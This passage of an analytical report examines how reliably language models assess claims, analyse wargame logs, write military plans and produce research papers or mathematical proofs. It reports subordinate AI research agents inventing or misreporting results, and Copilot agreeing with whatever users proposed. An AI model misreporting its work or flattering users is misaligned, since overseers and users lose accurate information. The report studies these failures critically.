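A model's score against human judgement means little unless the humans agree with each other. Two experts might well differ on whether the claim about teachers is partly true or contradicted. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, RAND relied on individual experts' ratings and didn't measure how often a second expert would have chosen the same category. If experts agree on only 80% of the claims, even an excellent reader couldn't score much above 80%.

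Andrew Keith's 2025 thesis at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies has the same gap, at least in the summary on Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*. Keith asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to categorise the political objectives of past wars and compared their answers with a human research team's. ChatGPT matched the team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. The models were notably bad at giving territorial defence the right priority. Keith concludes that decision-makers can't blindly trust such models for high-level strategic analysis.

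Political objectives are hard to categorise even for people who know a war well. When Britain sent a task force to the Falklands in 1982, it was defending territory, upholding the islanders' right to choose their government, and showing that states couldn't gain from aggression. A coder who has to pick the main objective could justify choosing any of these.

Whether ChatGPT's 60% agreement is good depends on how often the human coders agreed with each other, and Air University gives no figure for that. If two historians each pick the best category 80% of the time and never make the same mistake, they will agree in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8), and ChatGPT would be nearly as good a match as a second historian. If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree in about 90% of cases, and 60% looks poor. A team that discussed its answers would probably be more reliable than one historian, which suggests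 that 60% is a poor result.

The number of categories matters just as much. If there were two equally common objectives, random guessing would match the team half the time, and DeepSeek's 53% would be barely better than chance. With six equally common objectives, guessing would match only 17% of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. DeepSeek's kappa would be 0.06 with two categories ((0.53 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50)) and about 0.43 with six.

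ChatGPT's seven-point lead over DeepSeek may also be due to chance. If the two models made their mistakes independently, Keith would have needed nearly 400 cases to make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap that size. Both models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The coding test was only part of the thesis. A second official summary, on Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*, describes a study of the RAND Strategy Assessment System and doesn't mention ChatGPT or DeepSeek. In this automated wargame from the 1980s, "Sams" made decisions for the United States and "Ivans" for the Soviet Union. They followed rules written by people, but the rules became so complicated that military staff couldn't interpret or control them, and the users stopped using the system. Language models are worse in this respect because nobody has written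 down the rules by which ChatGPT ranks a country's war aims.

Each summary fits the research question on its page, and someone who read only one would misunderstand the thesis. The page about language models presents Keith's work as an answer to a question about retrieval systems and compliance with ICD 203, which a test on past wars can hardly settle. A deep research tool that found one of these pages could summarise it accurately and still misdescribe what Keith did.

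### Newer models and other documents

Other researchers have tested more recent models, though not on defence reports. In August 2025, *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, compared how well models avoid factual hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the text supplied. The Chinese edition covers 37 Chinese and American models. GPT-5's thinking and automatic modes took the top two places, followed by the Claude 4 Opus series. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro ranked highest among the Chinese models.

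Overall, the models were better at staying faithful to a text than at getting facts right, which is a good reason to give a model the documents instead of asking it to remember them. But HKU Business School's explainer, *Hallucination*, defines faithfulness broadly, counting formatting errors and missed instructions as failures. A model that follows instructions well might still mistake a partly true claim for a true one. GPT-5 is also more than a year old now.

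A fact-checking test resembles RAND's more closely. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how Matthew DeVerna and his co-authors asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already checked. The models chose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They did poorly, even with reasoning and web search, but improved a lot when the researchers supplied curated evidence. RAND's systems, however, worked from the right reports and still failed on about half of the claims.

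In Britain the Open Data Institute has built a benchmark of more than 22,000 questions and answers from government web pages on subjects such as tax and benefits. Models gave unreliable answers, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. But the institute generated its questions automatically, and RAND's trouble with o3 suggests that such questions may be too simple to resemble an analyst's. Google's FACTS Leaderboard measures factual accuracy more generally, and the best models on it get about a third of facts wrong, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. That article is another AI-written summary, so the figure is only a rough one.

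Nobody seems to have published results for a 2026 model on RAND's claims, though the test would cost little to run. Newer models would probably score higher, but the gain could come entirely from the easy categories. RAND would therefore need to publish the errors by category, in particular how often each system accepts a partly true or unsupported claim as true.

Deep research tools also choose what to read, and a test of reading can't detect a poor choice of sources. In *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of an event held by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, researchers describe a study of the answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave about the conflicts over Gaza, Taiwan and Ukraine. They argue that most established news outlets block the software that collects text for AI companies, and that state-aligned media from authoritarian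 countries fill the gap. If a model perfectly summarised an article from one of these state-aligned outlets, a test like RAND's would count the summary's claims as true, because the test checks only whether the document supports them.

### The warning from Chengdu

In August 2026, news sites in several countries reported that Chinese fighter designers had found AI models inventing military data. RBC-Ukraine ran the headline *Вигадує характеристики та зброю* ("It invents specifications and weapons"). In *Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации*, Antipov (2026) wrote on the Russian site SecurityLab that neural networks confidently make up the characteristics of missiles, radars and entire bases.

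MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026) traces the story to a paper that Zhang Xianzhe published on 20 June in the Chinese journal *Information Studies: Theory & Application*. Zhang is an engineer at the AVIC Chengdu Aircraft Research and Design Institute, which designed the J-20 stealth fighter and is working on its successor, the J-36. The South China Morning Post reported on the paper on 19 August, and the other sites covered it within days.

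None of these accounts describes an experiment or names a model, a set of questions or an error rate. In MiGFlug's version, Zhang warns that models "can invent aircraft specifications" and get radar ranges and frequency bands wrong, but the headlines reported this as something that had happened. MiGFlug adds that the paper reads like the work of someone who has tried to use such a tool, but that is the site's guess. Pekingnology's *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* accuses the newspaper of habitually exaggerating early-stage Chinese research, which is another reason not to cite the story as a test result. Coverage on multiple sites adds no evidence, because they all depend on one paper.

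Two years earlier, Zhang Huaping of the Beijing Institute of Technology and colleagues, including researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences, had published an actual test. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024), they wrote that existing models hallucinated too seriously to be used directly for military open-source intelligence. They collected about 100,000 records of military dialogue and used them to tune LLaMA-13B, a small model from Meta. The resulting model, ChatBIT, beat a similar model called Vicuna-13B on every measure they used.

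Those measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are poor tests of hallucination. Suppose the reference answer is "The radar can detect fighters at a range of 300 kilometres" and the model writes 30 instead of 300. Ten of the eleven words match, so the answer scores 91% on the simplest version of ROUGE even though the range is wrong by a factor of ten. ChatBIT may well invent fewer numbers than Vicuna, but that can't be established from these scores.

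Zhang Xianzhe's concern is still reasonable. Designers shape a stealth aircraft around the radars they expect it to face, so a wrong frequency band early on could leave it visible to the radars it actually faces. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Savaşları bir anda tersine çevirecek hata tespit edildi*, he proposes that defence organisations restrict models to reliable military data, build searchable databases for checking answers, write clearer prompts, and use different AI systems to check each other's output.

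A reliable database should reduce the number of radars a model invents, but it won't ensure that the model reads an entry correctly. RAND's systems made mistakes even with trustworthy documents. Cross-checking between models works only if they make different mistakes. If two models each overlook 30% of errors independently, both will overlook only 9%, but if they learned from the same faulty web page, the second may miss the same errors as the first.

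Some of the errors that Zhang worries about are much easier to catch than others. A simple calculation would reveal Antipov's example of a planned route that is longer than the aircraft's combat radius allows, and an ordinary engineering check would reveal a part that can't withstand the expected load. Neither check would reveal an air base that doesn't exist. An analyst would have to look for it in imagery or other reporting, and Zhang points out that such checks become harder as the volume of output grows. If nobody looks and the base goes into a simulation, the software will simulate sorties from it as if it were real.

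## Models that analyse wargames and simulations

Simulation software records more than anyone can comfortably read. A single battle in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame that defence analysts also use, can produce a log of thousands of detections, launches and hits, and analysts often run the same battle many times. The log also includes activity from anything fictional in the scenario, such as sorties from an air base that does not exist. Researchers in Britain and China have given such logs to language models to analyse. Others have had models write plans and then tested them in a simulation.

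### The British project

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded six months of research with the engineering company Frazer-Nash into whether a language model could reliably and securely answer questions about the output of the wargame Command: Modern Operations. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*, published in July 2025, gives the example of an engagement involving sea, air and land units. The model was meant to help an analyst understand how the battle ended and which factors decided it. Neither organisation has published the questions.

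Frazer-Nash's researchers looked at local models, which run on an organisation's own computers, to avoid sending scenario data to an outside company. They combined a local model with retrieval-augmented generation. Frazer-Nash concedes in *How large language models could change the game in battlefield simulation* (2025) that local models are less powerful than online ones such as ChatGPT. Hsieh (謝沛學), of Taiwan's defence research institute, also chose an offline model with retrieval, and examined it with the same wargame. Hsieh was also worried about leaks, and adds that the safety filters in some models block questions a military researcher needs to ask.

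The British team tested a set of possible uses in two phases and built a tool to measure how accurate and reliable the answers were. Neither organisation has published any figures from that tool, though the project may well have produced good evidence. Frazer-Nash calls the result "a resounding yes", while Dstl says more cautiously that models can help "if used in the right way". Both claim that the system reduces the analyst's workload, but neither reports how much time it saves or compares an analyst using it with one working without it.

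Accuracy figures would be particularly useful here because retrieval suits some questions about a log much better than others. If 212 of a log's 4,000 lines record a missile launch and the search passes the model the 30 most relevant lines, the model can describe one launch but can't count them all. Any "how many" question needs a database query that covers every line. Dstl and Frazer-Nash mention formats such as CSV, which would make this easy, but don't say whether their system ran such queries.

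Frazer-Nash's article also describes Red as the friendly side and Blue as the enemy, the reverse of the usual Western convention (Chinese forces do call themselves Red). A model that made the same mistake when summarising a wargame would name the wrong side as the winner, in a sentence that still reads well.

### Describing, calculating and proposing

A model can describe existing results. Given a table in which the defender wins 12 of 20 runs, it writes that the defender won 12 of 20, and a reviewer can check the sentence against the table.

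A language model can also use tools to calculate, by writing instructions for ordinary software that does the arithmetic. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) describes a system in which a model called the Operator writes code that starts a simulation, a program called the Executor runs the code and returns the results, and a model called the Interpreter turns the charts into text. If the code fails, the Executor returns an error message and the Operator tries again. This should prevent guessed movement times like those that Wilcox and Pfaff reported from the classified wargame of May 2025. But the Executor only detects code that won't run. If the Operator enters a kill probability of 0.5 when the study specifies 0.7, the simulation runs normally and produces a result based on the wrong value. A reviewer therefore needs the code and the inputs as well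 as the result.

A model can also propose a course of action, the military term for a candidate plan, such as moving one battery to the other side of the harbour. There is no table to check the plan against, so somebody has to test it. That test can be no more reliable than the simulation or expert it depends on.

A finished report can present a measured hit rate, a calculated average and a recommendation on the same page in the same confident tone, although a reviewer would have to check each in a different way.

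### Five reports from fifty simulated battles

In November 2025, Zhang and Li, two researchers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, published a system that uses language models to analyse military simulations. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* starts from one scenario, changes some of its conditions to create five cases, and runs each case ten times. The simulation saved files that recorded how each battle developed, and its own software calculated performance figures for both sides.

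Their system writes five types of report. For the one that covers all ten runs of a case, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the files from one run, reconstructs the battle and summarises the outcome. It can call on a tool to calculate figures such as hit rates.
2. It repeats this for the other runs, and a plotting tool draws the charts.
3. The model puts the figures and summaries into a table.
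4. From the table, it writes an assessment that gives the averages and the number of runs in which each side achieved its goal.

The most ambitious report compares all five cases and recommends how each side should configure its forces. The model writes it from summaries of the cases, without the original files, so it cannot detect later if it got a battle wrong in step 1. A US Army planning system described in Small Wars Journal has the same weakness, because the model that wrote its final briefing received only the other models' output. Zhang and Li guard against such errors mainly by instructing the model to check its work before answering.

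Three people and three models (DeepSeek-R1, Wenxin and Doubao) scored the reports out of ten. As a baseline, Zhang and Li used the same writing models without the separate steps or the tools. The averages below cover all three writing models.

| Report written from | System, human scorers | System, model scorers | Baseline, human scorers | Baseline, model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance figures, one run | 8.4 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
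| Performance figures, several cases | 7.6 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Battle files, one run | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Battle files, all runs of one case | 7.6 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Summaries of all cases | 7.5 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

The system beat the baseline on every type of report, by about 1.5 points on average, and took one to five minutes per report. But accuracy of the data analysis makes up only 30% of the score. Practicality makes up another 30%, and completeness and attractive layout make up 20% each. A report with the lowest possible mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 7.3. The human scorers gave lower scores than that to two reports by one of the system's models.

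The advantage over the baseline could have nothing to do with accuracy. The baseline had no plotting tool, so its reports probably looked worse. Five extra points for layout and two and a half for completeness would add 1.5 to the total. Zhang and Li don't report the accuracy marks separately. They also don't describe comparing the numbers in the reports with those from the simulation's own software, an obvious test that needs no scorers.

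Each score in Zhang and Li's full results may be based on a single report. Every score ends in 00, 33 or 67, as it would if three scorers' whole-number marks for one report were averaged. Averages over many reports would usually have other endings too.

The human and model scorers gave almost the same average score, and the DeepSeek scorer doesn't seem to have raised the scores of reports that a DeepSeek model wrote. But the people gave lower marks to the two reports at the bottom of the table, which matter most for research, than to the two on single runs, while the models rated the bottom two as highly as any. With three scorers on each side, this could be chance, or models may score long, complete reports higher than people who have to use them would.

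Models also score the same material differently from one run to the next. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro referee 378 moves from an exercise twice, with the same dice rolls. The second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the models could only adjust a difficulty number from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when they set the number themselves. Epstein thinks scoring from a list of criteria, as Zhang and Li's models did, is usually closer to setting the number than to adjusting it, but hasn't yet tested this.

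### Twelve wins in twenty runs

Suppose an analyst simulates the defence of the port 20 times and the defender wins 12 (these numbers are also invented). A model summarises the result as "The defender prevailed in 60% of runs, demonstrating the robustness of the three-battery plan." The percentage is correct, but it doesn't demonstrate that the plan is robust.

With 20 runs, however, a standard 95% interval for the defender's chance of winning is about 39% to 78%. An even contest is well within that range, and a fair coin comes up heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time, so 20 runs can't show that the plan is robust. The analyst would need roughly 370 runs to narrow the interval to five points on either side of 60%.

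The interval covers only random variation between simulation runs. Every run used the same assumptions, including the 0.7 chance that an interceptor destroys its target. With 2,000 runs the interval would shrink to between 58% and 62%, but if the real chance is 0.5, the analyst would have a precise estimate for an interceptor more effective than the real one.

Suppose that, of the eight runs the defender didn't win, the attacker won five and the software crashed in the other three. The defender's win rate is 60% if the analyst counts the crashes as defeats and 71% (12 out of 17) if the analyst leaves them out. Leaving them out is fair only if the crashes had nothing to do with the battle. If the program tends to crash when too many missiles are in the air, the missing runs are the heaviest attacks, and the defender would probably have lost them. The five defeats are also worth examining,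 because if four of them began with the loss of the same radar, the port may need a spare radar more than a fourth battery.

A model could report the uncertainty in the results if asked. In their published prompts, Zhang and Li ask for averages, successful missions, causes and recommendations, but not for intervals. Each of their cases had only ten runs. If one configuration won seven of ten and another four of ten, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 37% of the time even if the two were equally good. A model asked to explain the influence of each factor will probably give a reason for the gap anyway.

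Totals can hide disagreements about individual outcomes too. In Epstein's test, a panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out and the number of successes moved by only eight. Two models could agree that the defender won 12 of 20 runs but disagree about which 12. Epstein found that one published conclusion from the exercise rested on just 15 rulings, and recommends publishing this number for each conclusion.

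### Plans written by models

In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's AIP platform to write battalion plans, trained a model on military manuals, and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The model produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data, gave inconsistent answers and handled graphics poorly. Poor handling of graphics is a serious fault because much of a battalion plan is drawn on a map. The abstract doesn't report how often each result occurred.

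*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) presents a design and leaves validation to future work. In the proposed system, a language model extracts the mission from written orders, other software analyses terrain and sensor data, and a simulation compares the candidate plans. The commander keeps final authority. The map uses solid lines for observed enemy units and dashed lines for units whose position the AI has inferred. This feature is worth copying because it lets the commander see which parts of the picture are guesses, provided that the simulation also treats them as guesses. The paper claims that current AI can generate "all possible" courses of action, but it reports no experiment to support this.

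Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *IFPV* that a plan can read well and still be physically impossible. Their system, from Zhengzhou University in China, divides the planning between several models, checks hard constraints, and then tests the plan in a simulator against an opponent that predicts its moves. Compared with a single model writing the plan in one step, it improved mission success by 19.4% and cut costs by 41.7%. The result supports dividing the work between models, but it doesn't show that the plans are better than a human staff's, and a mistake in the simulator could reward a bad plan.

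The US Air Force has compared AI tools with people in a series of experiments called DASH. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), 97% of the best tool's plans in the third experiment were viable, compared with 48% of the plans by American, British and Canadian personnel. The people took about 19 minutes. The tools needed less than one minute, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account.

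That is a large gap, but it is between the best of several tools and people in general, on problems the organisers deliberately chose from outside those people's normal training. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the briefing data beforehand. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. It is unclear from either account how many of the tools used language models.

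Weather makes the comparison even harder. In the second experiment, tools made subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the conditions, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley reports that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone had fixed those mistakes.

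Some units have decided against using models for this step. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". His staff used them to draft orders instead. In an account from the Modern War Institute at West Point, an officer likewise wrote that AI took "a back seat" when the staff developed plans. AI was better at producing awkward questions about the plans, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through half an hour early.

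### Faster analysis and unread runs

In the second DASH experiment, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The Department of War reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a possible adjustment. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and a person would need 100 hours to check them all at one minute each. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the experiment, said a human would have to make sure the plans were viable. Staff could not check 6,000 plans an hour, so in practice they would look at the few that the software ranks highest.

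There is some direct evidence that an assistant draws people's eyes away from the simulation. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), a study by the simulation company CAE with Dstl, tested ten people as they guarded a simulated site with and without advice from a model. An eye tracker showed that they watched the simulation about 25% less with the assistant. In the busy version, they investigated 67% of the 14 threats with the assistant and 84% without it, a difference of about two threats. The share they resolved hardly changed.

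The participants were CAE employees with no military experience, using an unfamiliar system with a lot of text to read, so trained staff might do better. They rated the assistant as less trustworthy when the pressure rose, so they weren't trusting it blindly. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a separate game, in July 2025, in which a player deferred to the machine. The CAE participants may instead have been busy reading the assistant's output. Some of that output was false, including a main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and a reference to additional available armed units when there was only one. The researchers judged most of the assistant's advice credible but didn't measure its accuracy objectively.

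Speed can also give people more time for analysis. Bell's brigade could issue a first warning order in under half an hour, and he said the time saved went into more wargaming. His intelligence section received more than 25,000 reports in ten days, nearly two a minute around the clock. No staff could have read them all carefully, so without a model it would probably have left many unread.

With only 20 runs, an analyst can read some or all of the logs. Opening five of the 20 at random gives a 60% chance of finding at least one of the three crashes. A simple program that lists how every run ended could find all three before the model starts writing. Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub already treats "Analyse" and "Report" as separate stages of a wargame. A staff that asks a model for a finished report in one step loses that separation, and so loses the stage at which somebody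 would have seen the table of results before reading the prose.

In November 2025, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre in Norway let AI play a whole wargame by itself. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures". The AI followed the rules significantly better in a later session, after staff had put them into a structured format, though the centre gives no figures. Somebody had to check the moves to find out whether the first game had followed its own rules, because the coherent story would have been of little help.

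## Complete studies written by a model

The tests described so far cover single steps of a study, such as answering an examiner or summarising a battle, but some people have had a model do most of the work. For *Prospective Role of Chat GPT in the Military* (2023), Biswas, who worked at a children's hospital, asked ChatGPT what it could do for armed forces and edited the replies. The 19-page paper appeared three months after the chatbot's launch.

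### Two papers that began with a chatbot's answers

Biswas lists 34 uses, from translation to missile guidance, and includes "intelligence analysis" twice. The newest of the paper's six references dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so none of them can support a claim about what ChatGPT does. The conclusion mentions asking ChatGPT about "patient care", which is probably left over from a medical article.

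A specialist would spot some of the errors at once. One entry proposes that ChatGPT create secure encryption keys by finding patterns in data, but a key is secure only if nobody can predict it, and patterns make it easier to predict. Other entries have proved sound. Models now draft after-action reports, for example. A reader in 2023 could not tell from the writing which entries were good, because ChatGPT wrote them all in the same confident style.

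Biswas was open about the method, and warned that the claims were ChatGPT's own and that the real possibilities were still limited. But a warning that covers the whole paper doesn't help anyone judge a particular claim. In an open review, Tom Worthington of the Australian National University complained that Biswas hadn't identified which parts came from the AI. He also called the list "bland" and in line with conventional wisdom, like something a military committee or a firm of consultants might produce. Amit Verma, another reviewer, pointed out that users couldn't train ChatGPT on sensor logs or satellite images, though the paper repeatedly assumes they can. In a third open review (2023), the reviewer asked for more on ethics but called the article a valuable contribution to the debate.

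Johansson and Riihonen, who presented their paper at a NATO symposium in Portugal in May 2025, started from Biswas's list of uses and asked Microsoft Copilot to elaborate on each one until they ran out of questions. But they treated the conversations as research material, which they judged themselves, and they wrote the paper themselves.

Copilot's suggestions differed radically from ChatGPT's almost every time, even though both chatbots ran on OpenAI's models. Copilot also endorsed almost any use the researchers asked about. It acknowledged that a cloud service might not suit a unit without a connection only after long questioning. In one conversation it first listed wargames as a good use for language models and then said the models were unsuitable for wargames. When the researchers pointed out that its sources didn't contain what it had claimed, it suggested that they do their own research.

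Those concessions aren't strong evidence either, since a chatbot that agrees with everything will also agree with any doubts put to it. Johansson and Riihonen could tell which answers were sensible because they already knew the subject. They learned more about Copilot's abilities by giving it work to do. It quickly wrote a coherent incident report from the public transcript of a drone operation, which was thousands of lines long.

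Biswas's paper is mainly a record of what one chatbot produced in early 2023. Johansson and Riihonen also judge which uses are realistic and describe how a model can mislead someone who asks it about itself. Neither paper shows whether a model can do a whole study, because neither tested a model on a research question whose answer somebody could grade.

### Two research questions and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran that kind of test. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent is a model that can run code, search the web and keep working for many steps. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its main advantage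 is that the agent can't find the authors' answer online or remember it from training.

One question was about controlling the "personas" a language model adopts. The other was about building a detector that warns when the tables of data entering a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments.

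The agents did the engineering very well. They debugged the processors, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Subordinate agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the agent in charge caught it each time. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked experiments to get a better grade.

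The authors still rejected both papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The second agent tested several signals as possible detectors and, when they failed, argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". An analyst who searched six harbours and reported that a navy had no submarines would be making the same mistake.

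The agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds and made many of the objections that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They never started again with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A more lenient outside AI tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports.

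Caveats are a particular problem in defence analysis because readers expect them. A commander who reads that a finding is "subject to significant uncertainty" may take this as a sign of care. But if the staff misunderstood the question about the port, which concerned a month of attacks, adding caveats will not make the study answer it.

The sample is small, at two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewer rejected the drafts too. A second run of the detector question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, although that agent found real data. Newer models might do better, and the researchers plan to test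 some.

Before the experiment, nine of the authors' colleagues, out of eleven who answered the question, expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. That didn't happen, which is a reason to be cautious about guessing which steps a model will find hard. The colleagues gave the agents a median 30% chance of producing a paper that the authors would at least weakly accept.

Models have also written papers that conferences accepted. One of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 passed review at a workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues object that developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of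 them.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

The best evidence for autonomous research comes from mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era.

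That would be a remarkable change in a year. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that the mathematician who kept the list of problems didn't know about.

About 42% of the main results in the new collection came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If any step doesn't, the program rejects the proof. Readers therefore don't have to trust the author, whether a professor or a model wrote the proof.

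Without such a check, errors can get through. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one argument, on which two of the papers depended, had a wrong sign. It also revised 14 others because of problems in their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 include only manuscripts in which someone had found a problem.

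A checker also makes a low success rate tolerable. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it published progress on about 9% of them. If only one answer in ten is right, a perfect checker accepts that one and rejects the rest. With the same answers, a checker that is right 80% of the time, about the best that RAND's systems managed, would approve more wrong answers than right ones. A defence study also needs harder judgements than RAND's test did.

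### What Lean leaves unchecked

A paper can be wrong even if its accompanying proof passes in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this with school algebra. The researchers gave ChatGPT a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original gives 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorisation unprompted and produced a valid proof. The Lean code is sound, but the original proof is still wrong.

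They found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, published in September 2026. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably right, but a human referee still needs to check the paper.

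The same gap can open in a defence study, where a commander reads the prose and a checker tests the code.

Lean doesn't check whether a proof credits its sources either. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. An advisory group of mathematicians has asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A defence staff could attach the same record to a study with almost no extra work.

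Secrecy removes much of mathematics' advantage. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but gave the 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing them. Other mathematicians can't find errors in pages they haven't seen, and outsiders who want to check classified analysis are normally in the same position.

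### Why nobody can prove the size of a salvo

Lean could check part of the port study. It would confirm that the staff's assumptions give an average of 3.6 hits, but it would also confirm the arithmetic for a salvo of 30 missiles instead of 40, because it tests only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In mathematics the assumptions are part of the theorem, but defence analysts often spend most of their effort finding out whether theirs are true.

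The size of the salvo the adversary can fire is secret. Some people know the right number, but they are trying to keep it from the analyst and may plant a false one. Better intelligence may eventually reveal the right number, but perhaps years after the port needed its batteries.

Intentions are harder to determine because a leader may not have decided yet whether to attack, in which case no informant or intercepted message can reveal the decision. The decision may also depend on what the analyst recommends. If the port gets three batteries, the adversary may attack another port or build more missiles.

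A conclusion about a war that hasn't happened can't be checked against the outcome. If no attack comes, nobody learns whether three batteries would have been enough. Even an attack with five hits wouldn't show that the staff were wrong, because they had given a 29% chance of more than four.

A model that fails nine times out of ten can still be useful in mathematics, because a checker can separate its correct proofs from its wrong ones with little effort. There is no such checker for assessments of an adversary's intentions, so nobody can easily tell a model's good assessments from its bad ones. This doesn't show that a model can't write a good one, since human analysts can't prove their assessments either, and governments still need their judgements.

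Forecasts with a deadline can partly substitute for testing a study's predictions about a war. An analyst or a model can give a probability that a squadron will leave harbour by Friday, and on Saturday anyone with the right imagery can score the forecast. It takes about 80 forecasts rated at 70% to establish, to within ten percentage points, how often such events happen. A staff could collect that many about ship movements in a few months. Wars over the same port are too rare to test in this way, and skill at predicting departures may not carry over to predicting a war.

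### Which studies are within reach

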